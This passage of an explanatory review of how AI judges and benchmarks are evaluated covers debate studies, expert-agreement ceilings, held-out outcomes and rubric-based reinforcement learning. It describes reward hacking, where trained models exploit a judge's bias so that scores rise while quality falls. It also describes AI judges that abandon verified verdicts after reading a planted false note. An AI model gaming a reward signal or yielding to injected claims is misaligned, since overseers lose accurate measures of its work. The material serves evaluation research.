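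In the pairings where debate worked, the critic often gave the judge a concrete reason to reject a solution, such as an input on which the program fails or an example that breaks the proposed rule. These are close to demonstrations, since the judge can work through the example and see whether the critic is right. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires such evidence in its method for comparing models. A critic must support its claim with a "witness", for example a counterexample, that a verifier can check by reading only a short part of the answer. The verifier then upholds the claim, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. The paper tests the method on mathematics and names subjective evaluation as an area that lacks this structure.

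Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will also help with research ideas, experimental design and long-range planning, but they call this a hypothesis and did not test it. Debate is more plausibly helpful when an objection is decisive, such as the claim that a rival in Lisbon already repairs cargo bikes at customers' homes, because the judge can look for the rival. When an objection must be weighed, such as the risk of starting in one city, the judge has no example to work through.

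### Human and AI judges

The largest of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), compared human and AI judges. In it, 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, in three turns of at most 100 words per debater.

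The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

These numbers support the abstract's claim that debate is a viable path towards human oversight less strongly than they appear to. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. Judges chose between two statements, so 92 people guessing at random could quite easily score 57.6%. Part of the 16-point rise may come from the debate group's low starting score, since judges who guessed after reading the debate would have gained about nine points on average. The final gap of about nine points between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance in groups of this size.

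The judges' confidence was more useful here than in the COVID-19 study's consultancy sessions. Carro and colleagues (2026) pooled people who had read debates with people who were about to discuss one in a group, and 61.3% of their judgements were right. Of the judgements made with at least 85% confidence, 75% were right, but these made up only 28% of the total. An evaluator could accept the confident judgements and send the rest to someone else, although a quarter of those accepted would still be wrong.

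By contrast, the five commercial AI judges, given no special instructions, chose the true statement 85% to 93% of the time before reading anything, presumably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant, and the other three hardly changed. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

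To test whether debate could correct a mistaken model, the researchers told each AI judge to hold a general belief about the topic, which was true in half the cases and false in the other half. Two of the five commercial models improved significantly, with GPT-4o rising from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, so the paper's title overstates its case. But even Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the true statement only 20% of the time when given a false belief. The instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it for good reasons, so some may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to recognize the true statement.

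Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. This fits the other studies. The human judges knew little about mirror life, and the successful critics in the programming study noticed errors that the judges had missed. If so, a board reviewing a business plan can learn from a debate what a distributor charges or how rivals have responded in the past, but not how much risk it should accept.

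### A judge that saw the evidence and still changed its mark

If arguments are unreliable, the judge could inspect the work itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested AI agents as judges that can run code, query databases and open files before deciding whether another agent completed its task.

In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge queried the database, confirmed all 200 rows were there, and gave the work 0.99 out of 1. The researchers then ran the judge again with one extra sentence, a false note suggesting that an earlier expert review had found the work incomplete. The judge again confirmed all 200 rows but gave the work 0.70 and failed it.

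The full study used four judges and five sets of tasks whose correct verdicts were known. For each task the researchers took the majority of three verdicts without a note, then the majority of three with a note asserting the opposite. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. Some of these verdicts might have changed in a second run without a note, since a majority of three doesn't remove all random variation. But the wording of the note clearly mattered in a related test with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Asserting a fault moved the judge much more than asking it to check for the fault, and a claim from a "domain expert" moved it more than one from another AI judge.

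A panel of three models examined how the verdicts had gone wrong. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the four judges. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note, as in the database case. The two open models more often stopped investigating too early or invented evidence.

The Claude judges' verdicts changed more often in runs where they took more steps. This doesn't prove that extra checking does harm, because difficult cases may both take longer and leave more room for doubt. Still, the result suggests that telling a judge to look harder may not be enough.

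An instruction to distrust earlier reviews worked better, cutting the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%. But it also cut the share of the judge's wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. About a third of these corrections came from a better investigation, so the instruction removed some of the note's useful effect.

An evaluator might avoid this trade-off by asking the judge for a verdict before showing it the earlier review as a list of points to check. Brown and colleagues tried four remedies, but not this one. The order matters for human referees too, since a manager who forwards a plan with the comment "legal thinks this is a mess" will not get an independent opinion of it.

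### What a panel adds

Another common remedy is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. How much this helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The panel is right 78.4% of the time, about eight points better than one judge. If the judges share a source of error in half of all cases, such as the same misleading note, they all give the same verdict in those cases. That verdict is still right 70% of the time, but the second and third judges add nothing to it. The panel's overall accuracy falls to 74.2%, the average of 70% and 78.4%.

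| Number of judges | Always independent | Identical verdicts in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 78.7% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 85.0% |

Seven judges who share errors half the time do barely better than three independent ones, so an evaluator may gain more from adding a different kind of judge than from running the same model four more times. Majority voting also relies on each judge being right more often than not. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three independent judges is right only 35.2% of the time.

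Carro and colleagues (2026) also tested panels, combining the human judges' answers by majority vote. The panels' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%. These percentages imply about 72 panels, so weighting improved the total by only two correct answers.

Discussion after the debate didn't improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. It tended to make AI judges conform. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, against 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority judge changed its answer 54% of the time, and the panels' overall accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

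After discussion, seven-judge panels made up of different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the study doesn't show whether the models or the personas caused the difference.

Expanding the panels from three AI judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any method. This was partly because the researchers gave false beliefs to most of the judges in half of the panels, which kept the accuracy of voting close to 50% regardless of panel size. Panels of ordinary AI judges might gain more from extra members.

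These calculations all assume that a judge can be right. For a matter of taste, an evaluator first has to define "right". For example, the undertaker has two sober logos, one with serifs and one without. If the question is which logo more customers would prefer, a survey could find the correct answer. If it is which one the undertaker prefers, the undertaker can say. But if it is which logo is *better*, and informed designers still disagree after looking again, there may be no correct answer for a panel to find.

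A panel will return a majority verdict anyway. Suppose 60% of qualified designers prefer the serifs. A panel of three chosen at random will then choose the serifs 64.8% of the time, and a panel of seven 71.0% of the time. A very large panel will almost always choose them. A larger panel is better at finding out what most designers like, but its verdict doesn't show that the other 40% are mistaken.

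### Limiting what a referee can decide

The people who run a review process can limit a referee's authority to the points it judges reliably. *AgonAlpha* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that searches for stock-trading formulas. One AI agent proposes formulas, tests them and writes a report. A second agent, the reviewer, looks for reasons to reject the report. The reviewer works in a fresh session through a different model connection, receives the proposer's files and can rerun any test.

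An outside platform, WorldQuant BRAIN, estimates how good a formula is by running it on market data with its own simulator. The reviewer instead audits the report on five points, only one of which can change the score.

| What the reviewer checks | What happens if it finds a problem |
|---|---|
| Do the formula, settings and results match the platform's records, with no use of future data? | The score becomes zero if the reviewer verifies fabrication |
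| Does each part of the formula fit the explanation given for it? | A warning |
| Is there a reason for each unusual number? | A warning |
| Is the best year's score more than five times the worst year's? | A warning |
| Is the formula too similar to one already submitted? | A warning |

The first check resembles refereeing in security, because the reviewer can compare a report with the platform's records or run the test again. The second and third require judgement. A warning on these points stays attached to the report but does not change its score, even if the warning is well argued.

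The reviewer audited 24 reports and used its power to set a score to zero on two of them. In one, the proposer had copied the results of a different formula. In the other, the formula did not carry out the mechanism the report described. Anyone can confirm the copying from the records. The second case is less clear-cut because someone has to interpret the description before comparing it with the formula, and the mismatch could be an honest mistake. The reviewer attached warnings to eleven others, mostly about formulas that depend on particular market conditions or duplicate earlier ones. These counts don't measure how many fabrications the reviewer missed or how many of its warnings were justified.

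The cargo-bike company could adopt the same rule. An AI reviewer could block the plan over a decisive objection, such as the broken budget limit, but could only attach a note about one that must be weighed, such as the distributor's fee. This would stop a persuasive but mistaken critic from blocking a good plan.

The rule also lets a bad plan through if none of its faults can be proved. That matters less in AgonAlpha, because the platform gives a weak formula a low score whether or not the reviewer objects. The company has no such platform, so someone on its board has to read the warnings and judge how serious they are together.

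## Testing against held-out expert judgements and later outcomes

A board can test an AI judge on cases with known answers before relying on its opinion of a plan. Held-out scoring means testing on cases, judges or outcomes that played no part in development or training. The landing-page researchers, for example, tested on kinds of task they had set aside. The meaning of the score depends on where the answers come from.

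Suppose a model uses weather readings to classify 1,000 past days as rainy or dry, none of which were in its training data, and gets 900 right. If future days resemble those, the model will be right about 90% of the time. Whether it rained doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so the correct answers would be the same whoever collected them.

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 pairs of research proposals, and the correct answer for each pair is the proposal that one senior scientist preferred. A score of 90% shows that the model can predict this scientist's preferences on proposals of this length, given the time she spent on them. The score would be the same whether she had excellent judgement or simply favoured fashionable topics. The same model might score only 60% against a second scientist's preferences.

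### How TASTE (research proposals) collected its answers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most careful attempt to build such a test for research judgement. It is a set of AI safety research proposals, not the graphic design dataset of the same name. An AI system wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged them.

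Four researchers read the proposals for each question. Each gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements with their partners, and revised their scores individually. Reading and discussion took about ten minutes per proposal.

The two pairs of researchers never spoke to each other, so each pair's judgements could serve as a held-out check on the other's. The table shows how often a researcher comparing two proposals for the same question preferred the same one as the researchers in the other pair, where guessing would give 50%.

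| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, but this compares all preferences before discussion with only the strongly confident ones after it. Across all preferences, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. Among strongly confident preferences, it rose from 59% to 68%, but the 68% rests on just 65 comparisons and the difference could easily be chance. Averaging the two partners' original scores didn't help, which suggests that any gain from discussion came from what the partners told each other.

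Baig and colleagues built the final test from pairs of proposals, which could answer different questions. They kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, with the confident researcher's preference as the correct answer.

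Researchers from the other discussion pairs agreed with 77% of these answers. Often none of them had scored both proposals, so the calculation drew each proposal's score at random from the researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the answer. The two scores may therefore have come from a generous scorer and a strict one. On the 50 proposal pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement.

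One researcher decided 38 of the 92 answers and another decided 27, so the test largely measures how well a model predicts those two people's judgements, which may differ from those of other experts in the field. In an informal trial with an earlier system, the research team chose the two best of 40 AI-written proposals and entered them anonymously in a real selection round. The selectors ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

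### What filtering for agreement removes

The filters discard cases where experts are unsure or see little difference. After discussion, the data contained about 8,500 comparisons between proposals for different questions in which both sides expressed a preference. Only 135 (1.6%) involved a strongly confident researcher and a gap of two points, and agreement on those was 79%. Agreement was 49% to 51% when researchers had weak or medium confidence, as they did in nine in ten comparisons.

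A good score on the final pairs therefore shows that a model can recognise a large difference that a confident expert has already noticed. A laboratory choosing between three respectable proposals usually faces smaller differences, where the test offers no guidance and two experts would agree about as often as by chance.

It is also unclear whether a new panel would reach 77%. Baig and colleagues used the same ten researchers' scores to justify the filters and to calculate the agreement figure. When four of the researchers rated proposals for a further 24 questions, written by a slightly different process, they agreed much less, and Baig and colleagues left that batch out.

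A language model sorted 129 disagreements from the discussion transcripts by their main cause. In 32% of them, a researcher had misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know of earlier work. More time or a better-written proposal would fix most of these. In 23%, the researchers expected different experimental results, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings. Running the experiment might settle these. In 21%, the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of finishing the project. An experiment couldn't settle these, and both researchers may have been right by their own standards.

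### Claude Fable 5's score

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, instructing each to predict the preference of the researcher who had set the answer rather than give its own. The models scored between 41% and 60%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest.

With only 92 pairs, luck has a large effect on the score. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent cases is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

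For p = 0.6 and n = 92 this is 0.051. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5's interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many pairs. The true error is probably larger than the formula gives, because the pairs aren't independent. Four of the proposals appear in 40 of the 92 pairs, so misjudging one of them can lower a model's score by up to ten percentage points.

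Picking the best of many models adds to the problem. If all 19 had guessed at random and independently, the chance that at least one would reach 60% is about one in two. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is some evidence of skill. But when Baig and colleagues asked the models for their own opinions instead of a prediction, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and overtook Fable 5, so the rankings deserve little weight.

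Newer models did no better. Nine of the 19 came out after Fable 5, and they scored between 46% and 59%. On 92 pairs, guessing could plausibly produce any one of these scores.

Some of the models' errors came from a rule specific to this panel. The researchers and the models were both instructed to judge each proposal on its merits, not on how well it answered the question it was written for, but the models often favoured the more relevant proposal anyway. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but in only 31% of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. A client who had commissioned a proposal to answer a question might well prefer the more relevant one.

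The 77% comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals, while each model worked alone. Before discussion, strongly confident researchers who saw a gap of two points agreed with their held-out colleagues on 59% of comparisons across questions. Fable 5 scored about the same, though on different pairs. The study therefore shows that models fell short of researchers who had conferred, but not that they fell short of a researcher reading alone for a few minutes.

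### The highest score a perfect judge could reach

Even a judge that always chose the better proposal would score below 100% if some of the experts' answers were wrong. Its score would depend on how often the experts are right, which can be estimated from how often they agree with each other.

Suppose every pair has a better proposal on which all experts would agree if they made no errors. Each expert reports this shared answer with probability q, and experts make errors independently of one another. Two experts agree if both report the shared answer or both miss it, so their agreement rate A is

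A = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q, and taking the solution in which experts are right more often than not, gives

q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If A is 0.77, then q is (1 + √0.54) / 2, or about 0.87. A perfect judge matches an expert's answer whenever the expert is right, so it would score about 87%.

An imperfect judge can also gain points by accident, when it makes the same mistake as the expert. If it finds the shared answer with probability a, its expected score s is

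s = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

and therefore

a = (s − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

A score of 60% gives a = (0.60 − 0.133) / 0.735, or about 64%. By this estimate, Fable 5 finds the shared answer 64% of the time and an expert finds it 87% of the time, a gap of 23 points compared with 17 in the raw scores.

These numbers assume that the experts are equally noisy and that every pair is equally hard, but the data cast doubt on both assumptions. The researcher who set each answer was strongly confident, whereas the researchers who checked it could have any level of confidence, so the checks were probably noisier than the answers. The table shows the effect of changing either assumption while keeping agreement at 77%.

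| Assumption | Score of a perfect judge | Accuracy implied by a score of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and checks are both right 87% of the time | 87% | 64% |
| Answers are right 95% of the time, checks 80% | 95% | 61% |
| Answers are right 80% of the time, checks 95% | 80% | 67% |
| Experts always agree on 54% of pairs and split evenly on the rest | 77% | 69% on the pairs where they agree |

The ceiling moves by up to 18 points, but the implied accuracy stays between 61% and 69%. The small number of pairs creates much more uncertainty. Putting the ends of Fable 5's interval, 50% and 70%, into the original formula gives accuracies of 50% and 77%.

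Shared mistakes are harder to correct for. If most of the researchers favor confident writing, that bias will make them agree more often, and the estimate of q will be too high. A model with the same bias will also score higher than it should. No calculation from agreement rates can detect this bias.

There may also be no shared answer. Suppose that researchers make no errors, but in each pair 87% prefer one proposal and 13% prefer the other because they care more about novelty. Two researchers chosen at random would again agree 77% of the time, and the formula would again give 87%. But q would then be the size of the majority, and the model's 64% would be the rate at which it sides with that majority. Since a fifth of the disagreements came from differences in weighting, some of the pairs probably have no shared answer.

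### Checking the experts themselves

An evaluator can measure expert accuracy directly by hiding items with known answers among the real ones. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) did this with deep research reports, which are long surveys that AI agents write after searching the literature. The experts were PhD-level specialists who had each published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area. Each expert proposed six research questions, then chose the three resulting reports they felt surest about.

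The experts marked selected sentences as supported, inconclusive or contradicted by the literature. A quarter of the sentences were hidden tests. The researchers had planted an error in four out of five of these, such as a citation to the wrong paper or a finding extended beyond the population studied. The rest were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

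Without assistance, the experts got 60.8% of the hidden tests right. Given the mix of items, they must have correctly labelled between 51% and 76% of the planted errors, depending on how well they did on the true claims. The questions were factual and in the experts' own fields, and they could consult the literature. An expert panel's opinion of a proposal therefore can't serve as the truth just because it comes from experts.

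The same experts were much more accurate when they ruled on disagreements between an AI verifier and the existing labels. The verifier checked each claim and submitted evidence where it disagreed with the current label. The expert then compared the verifier's reasons with the existing ones and decided whether to change the label. After four rounds with increasingly capable verifiers, accuracy on the hidden tests had risen to 90.9%. Some of the gain may come from extra attention, because the experts also had several more chances to review disputed claims. Still, the result fits the finding from debate experiments that judges benefit when an opponent gives them something they can check.

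Huang and colleagues propose running benchmarks this way permanently, with labels that any tested model may challenge. This should improve the labels, but they are then no longer fully held out, because the model being tested can influence them. If a model's argument leads an expert to accept a wrong label, the model's mistake is scored as correct. The hidden tests limit this danger because their answers are fixed, but they only work for questions with factual answers, and nobody can plant a proposal whose true importance is known in advance.

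### Publication decisions as answers

Instead of using a panel, evaluators can use what later happened to a piece of work. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used the standing of the journal that published it. For management research, they sorted 19 journals into four tiers and drew 30 recent articles from each tier. A fixed procedure reduced each article to a short pitch with the research question and theory but no methods, results or names. The judges had to say which tier the article came from, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

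Eleven leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1% accuracy on the pitches. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members rated the same pitches, and their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties. Gong and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on 4,479 other pitches labelled by tier, and it reached 59.2%. In seven other social sciences, the best trained model scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

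The articles appeared after June 2025 and were not in the training set, so this is a held-out result. It shows that the wording of a research idea helps predict where the work will be published. It is much weaker evidence that the small model judges ideas better than editors do. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, and agreement within the study's human panels was barely above chance, so a majority vote was not very informative. The editors also lacked the methods and results they normally use. They were giving their opinion of an idea, while the model had been trained on thousands of examples of the classification being tested.

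The model may have learned which theories and topics the top journals like. Gong and colleagues argue that it picks up more than surface cues, partly because three different models did well and badly in roughly the same fields. But if top journals favour certain topics, all three models could have learned that preference. A researcher who used such a model to choose a project would get good advice about what editors will accept this year, but might get bad advice about a neglected problem.

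Gong and colleagues call the tier only a proxy for quality. An editor's decision is also a judgement, recorded later and by someone with more power. Its one advantage over the judgement of a panel convened for a study is that the editor faced the consequences.

### Citations and the direction of a field

Citations reflect the judgement of many more people, since every later author decides whether to cite a paper. *TastyBench*, an early-stage benchmark, measures research taste by how fast papers collect citations. It ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by their citations over about 15 months and asked models to choose between summaries of them. Leading models of the time predicted the ranking badly. The benchmark's creators concluded that the models did not have superhuman taste, but also suspect that citations are a flawed proxy for taste.

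Gong and colleagues point out that citations depend on the prestige of the journal and the authors' connections, and that reviewers can't see them when deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. A paper that releases a useful dataset may collect hundreds of citations within a year, while a careful study showing that a popular method fails may receive only a few, even though it may save other laboratories months of work. A model that fails to predict citations may therefore be bad at judging research, or it may judge research well but be bad at predicting what is fashionable among academics.

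*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the later work of whole research communities as its standard. Models read the literature as it stood in 2025 and write proposals, which earn points for resembling what the same communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, six models came close to the communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The score measures how well a model anticipates what researchers will publish, so it would be low both for a proposal better than anything the field thought of and for one that was merely odd.

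### Delay, luck and the options nobody tried

Outcomes such as profit or a successful experiment have several weaknesses as answers in a test of judgement, even though they look more like facts than editors' decisions do.

Luck limits how accurate a judge can appear, just as expert error does. Suppose good market-entry plans succeed 60% of the time and bad ones 40%, independently. A perfect judge, shown one of each, always picks the good plan. The good plan succeeds and the bad one fails 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and the reverse happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Among pairs with a clear winner, the perfect judge is therefore right only 69% of the time (36 / 52). A company that launched ten such pairs would get only about five clear winners and learn almost nothing about its judge from them.

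Most companies also see results only for the plans they approve. Suppose an AI judge approves 50 plans out of 100, and 30 of the 50 succeed. The company knows that 60% of the approved plans succeeded, but not how many of the 50 rejected plans would have. If 40 would have succeeded, the company would have done better to reverse every verdict, whereas if only 10 would have, the judge is valuable.

The management benchmark has the same gap, because all 120 of its articles were published somewhere. It can test whether a model tells a leading journal's article from a minor one's, but not whether the model recognises an idea that no journal would take. The citation benchmark has a similar gap, because it started from papers that already had at least 20 citations. Where mistakes do little harm, an organisation can fill the gap by trying a small random sample of the proposals its judge rejects. A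 laboratory can do this with week-long experiments, but the cargo-bike company can't enter countries its judge has rejected just to test the judge.

Old outcomes are available immediately, but a language model's training data may include them, so a correct answer may reflect recall instead of judgement. Using recent outcomes reduces this risk. Gong and colleagues used only articles published after June 2025 for this reason, though they note that they can't rule out that some were in commercial models' training data. Important outcomes also take years to appear, and by then the model being tested will have been replaced.

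Expert judgements can go out of date as standards change. The instructions for TASTE, which covers research proposals, give an example of a proposal that would have deserved the top score in December 2024. Someone has since done the work, so an identical proposal would now be worth little. The researchers rated the proposals between March and June 2026, but Baig and colleagues asked them all to judge as though it were 1 February, so that the standard would stay the same throughout the study. The standard has changed since then, and a model that gives the right answer for today's reader may fail a test based on the February standard. Evaluators therefore need to collect new judgements regularly and record the dates of the old ones.

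### When both options can be run

For some research decisions, the outcome of every option can be known within days. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) sets eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the result to decide what to try next. At least two human experts attempted each problem, and the model is compared with the best human attempt. Because the coding agent is always the same, differences in score between models reflect how well they choose and interpret experiments rather than how well they program.

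The test measures how much computing a researcher needs to reach the expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, needed about 43% as much as the expert, a multiplier of 2.3. With only eight problems, the multiplier's 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above 1. Although luck affects individual runs and people had to use judgement to choose the problems and scoring, nobody had to wait years for an outcome or guess how a rejected option would have turned out.

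This result doesn't contradict the near-chance scores on TASTE (research proposals), because the two tests measure different skills. Sherburn fixes the research problem in advance and measures how efficiently a model makes progress on it. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study were largely judging whether a problem was worth working on. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar division in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

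## Testing against a held-out judge while a model is trained

A small bias in an AI judge may do little harm when the judge marks finished work, because nobody wrote the work to suit that judge. The same bias does more harm when a model is trained on the judge's scores. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each request, the judge scores them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of requests, the model learns to do whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the answers. If a judge slightly overrates long market-entry plans, for example, the model will learn to write longer ones.

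Developers can watch for this by using two judges. A training judge supplies the scores that the model learns from, and a reference judge, which is not used in training, checks the results.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a method that many later studies build on:

1. A language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
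2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, marks each answer against the rubric.
4. The system combines the marks into a score between 0 and 1.
5. An update makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

In one version, an essential criterion is worth 1 point, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and an avoided pitfall 0.9. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. If the 16 answers average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.08, this answer is two standard deviations above average, and the update strongly reinforces it. In another version, which did better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark out of ten.

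Gunjal and colleagues compared this with training on marks out of ten from a judge that had no rubric. In relative terms, the best rubric version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations shows how much of the gain comes from the rubric and how much from the reference answer:

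| HealthBench score after training | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mark out of ten, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The two help about equally and work best together. The paper says even its weakest rubric method significantly beats a judge with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 percentage points.

GPT-4o-mini marked answers both in training and in the main HealthBench test. The test had its own rubrics, but if GPT-4o-mini gives higher marks for some feature unrelated to quality, a model that learned to produce that feature would score well in both. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but less likely to come from such a bias, because those questions have known answers.

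### How a score can rise while quality falls

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in the judge's scores averages out over many answers. A bias that adds the same amount to every score is also harmless, because it doesn't change the ranking of the answers. A bias towards something the model can change, such as length or a confident tone, is dangerous. Reward hacking occurs when training increases how much this bias adds to the score while true quality stalls or falls.

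The invented figures below leave out noise. The last two columns show reference judges that share all or half of the training judge's bias.

| Check | True quality | Bias | Training judge | Reference, same bias | Reference, half the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

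Quality is highest at check 1 and ends below where it started, but the training judge's score rises throughout. A reference judge with the same bias also gives higher scores as quality falls. If the reference judge has half the bias, its score falls only after check 2, so a developer who relied on it would keep the model from check 2, which is worse than the one from check 1.

### What a three-model panel confirmed

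Nobody can observe true quality in real training, so researchers use the best reference they can find. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as that reference. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak training judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The panel marked the same answers against the same rubrics and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed.

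The researchers first compared the judges with human experts on about 3,200 marks in each field. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, the measure used in the programming debates, which is within the range of agreement between human graders on similar tests. The strong training judge scored 80 in both fields, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

The seemingly small gap between the weak judge and the others mattered a great deal in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated what share all three panel members rejected, giving important criteria more weight.

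| Training judge | Field | New credit the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 39% at first, 65% by the end |
| Weak | Science | 63% at first, 75% by the end |
| Strong | Medicine | 15% to 21% throughout |
| Strong | Science | 19% to 28% throughout |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, only 35% of the new credit had support from any panel member. An accuracy test can miss this, partly because the experts had marked answers by GPT-4 models, which had not trained on these judges' scores.

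The trained model still ended up better than it began, at least by the rubrics. The panel's scores and HealthBench scores, which came from GPT-4.1, developed as follows in the medical runs:

| Training step | Panel, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 200 | 36.5% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 37.9% | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 36.0% | 27.7% | 31.6% |

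With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about 19% of its gain, calculated from the scores Mahmoud and colleagues report (they state 25%). The training judge's score was highest at or near the last check, so it gave no sign that training should stop.

### Faults in the rubric

Suppose a rubric requires an answer to name two side effects of a drug and explain when to call a doctor. A weaker judge may give credit for the side effects alone, while a better judge with the same rubric will catch the omission. Accepting one part of a requirement and overlooking another was the most common judging error in the study, at 33% of cases.

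Suppose an answer meets every criterion in the rubric but adds three false statements that no criterion covers. A second judge who applies the rubric correctly will also give the answer full marks, because the fault is in the rubric. Exposing this fault takes a judge who works without the rubric.

The panel therefore compared the original model's answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge, on 500 medical questions. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

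| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding something, such as a false claim. The answers nearly tripled in length during training.

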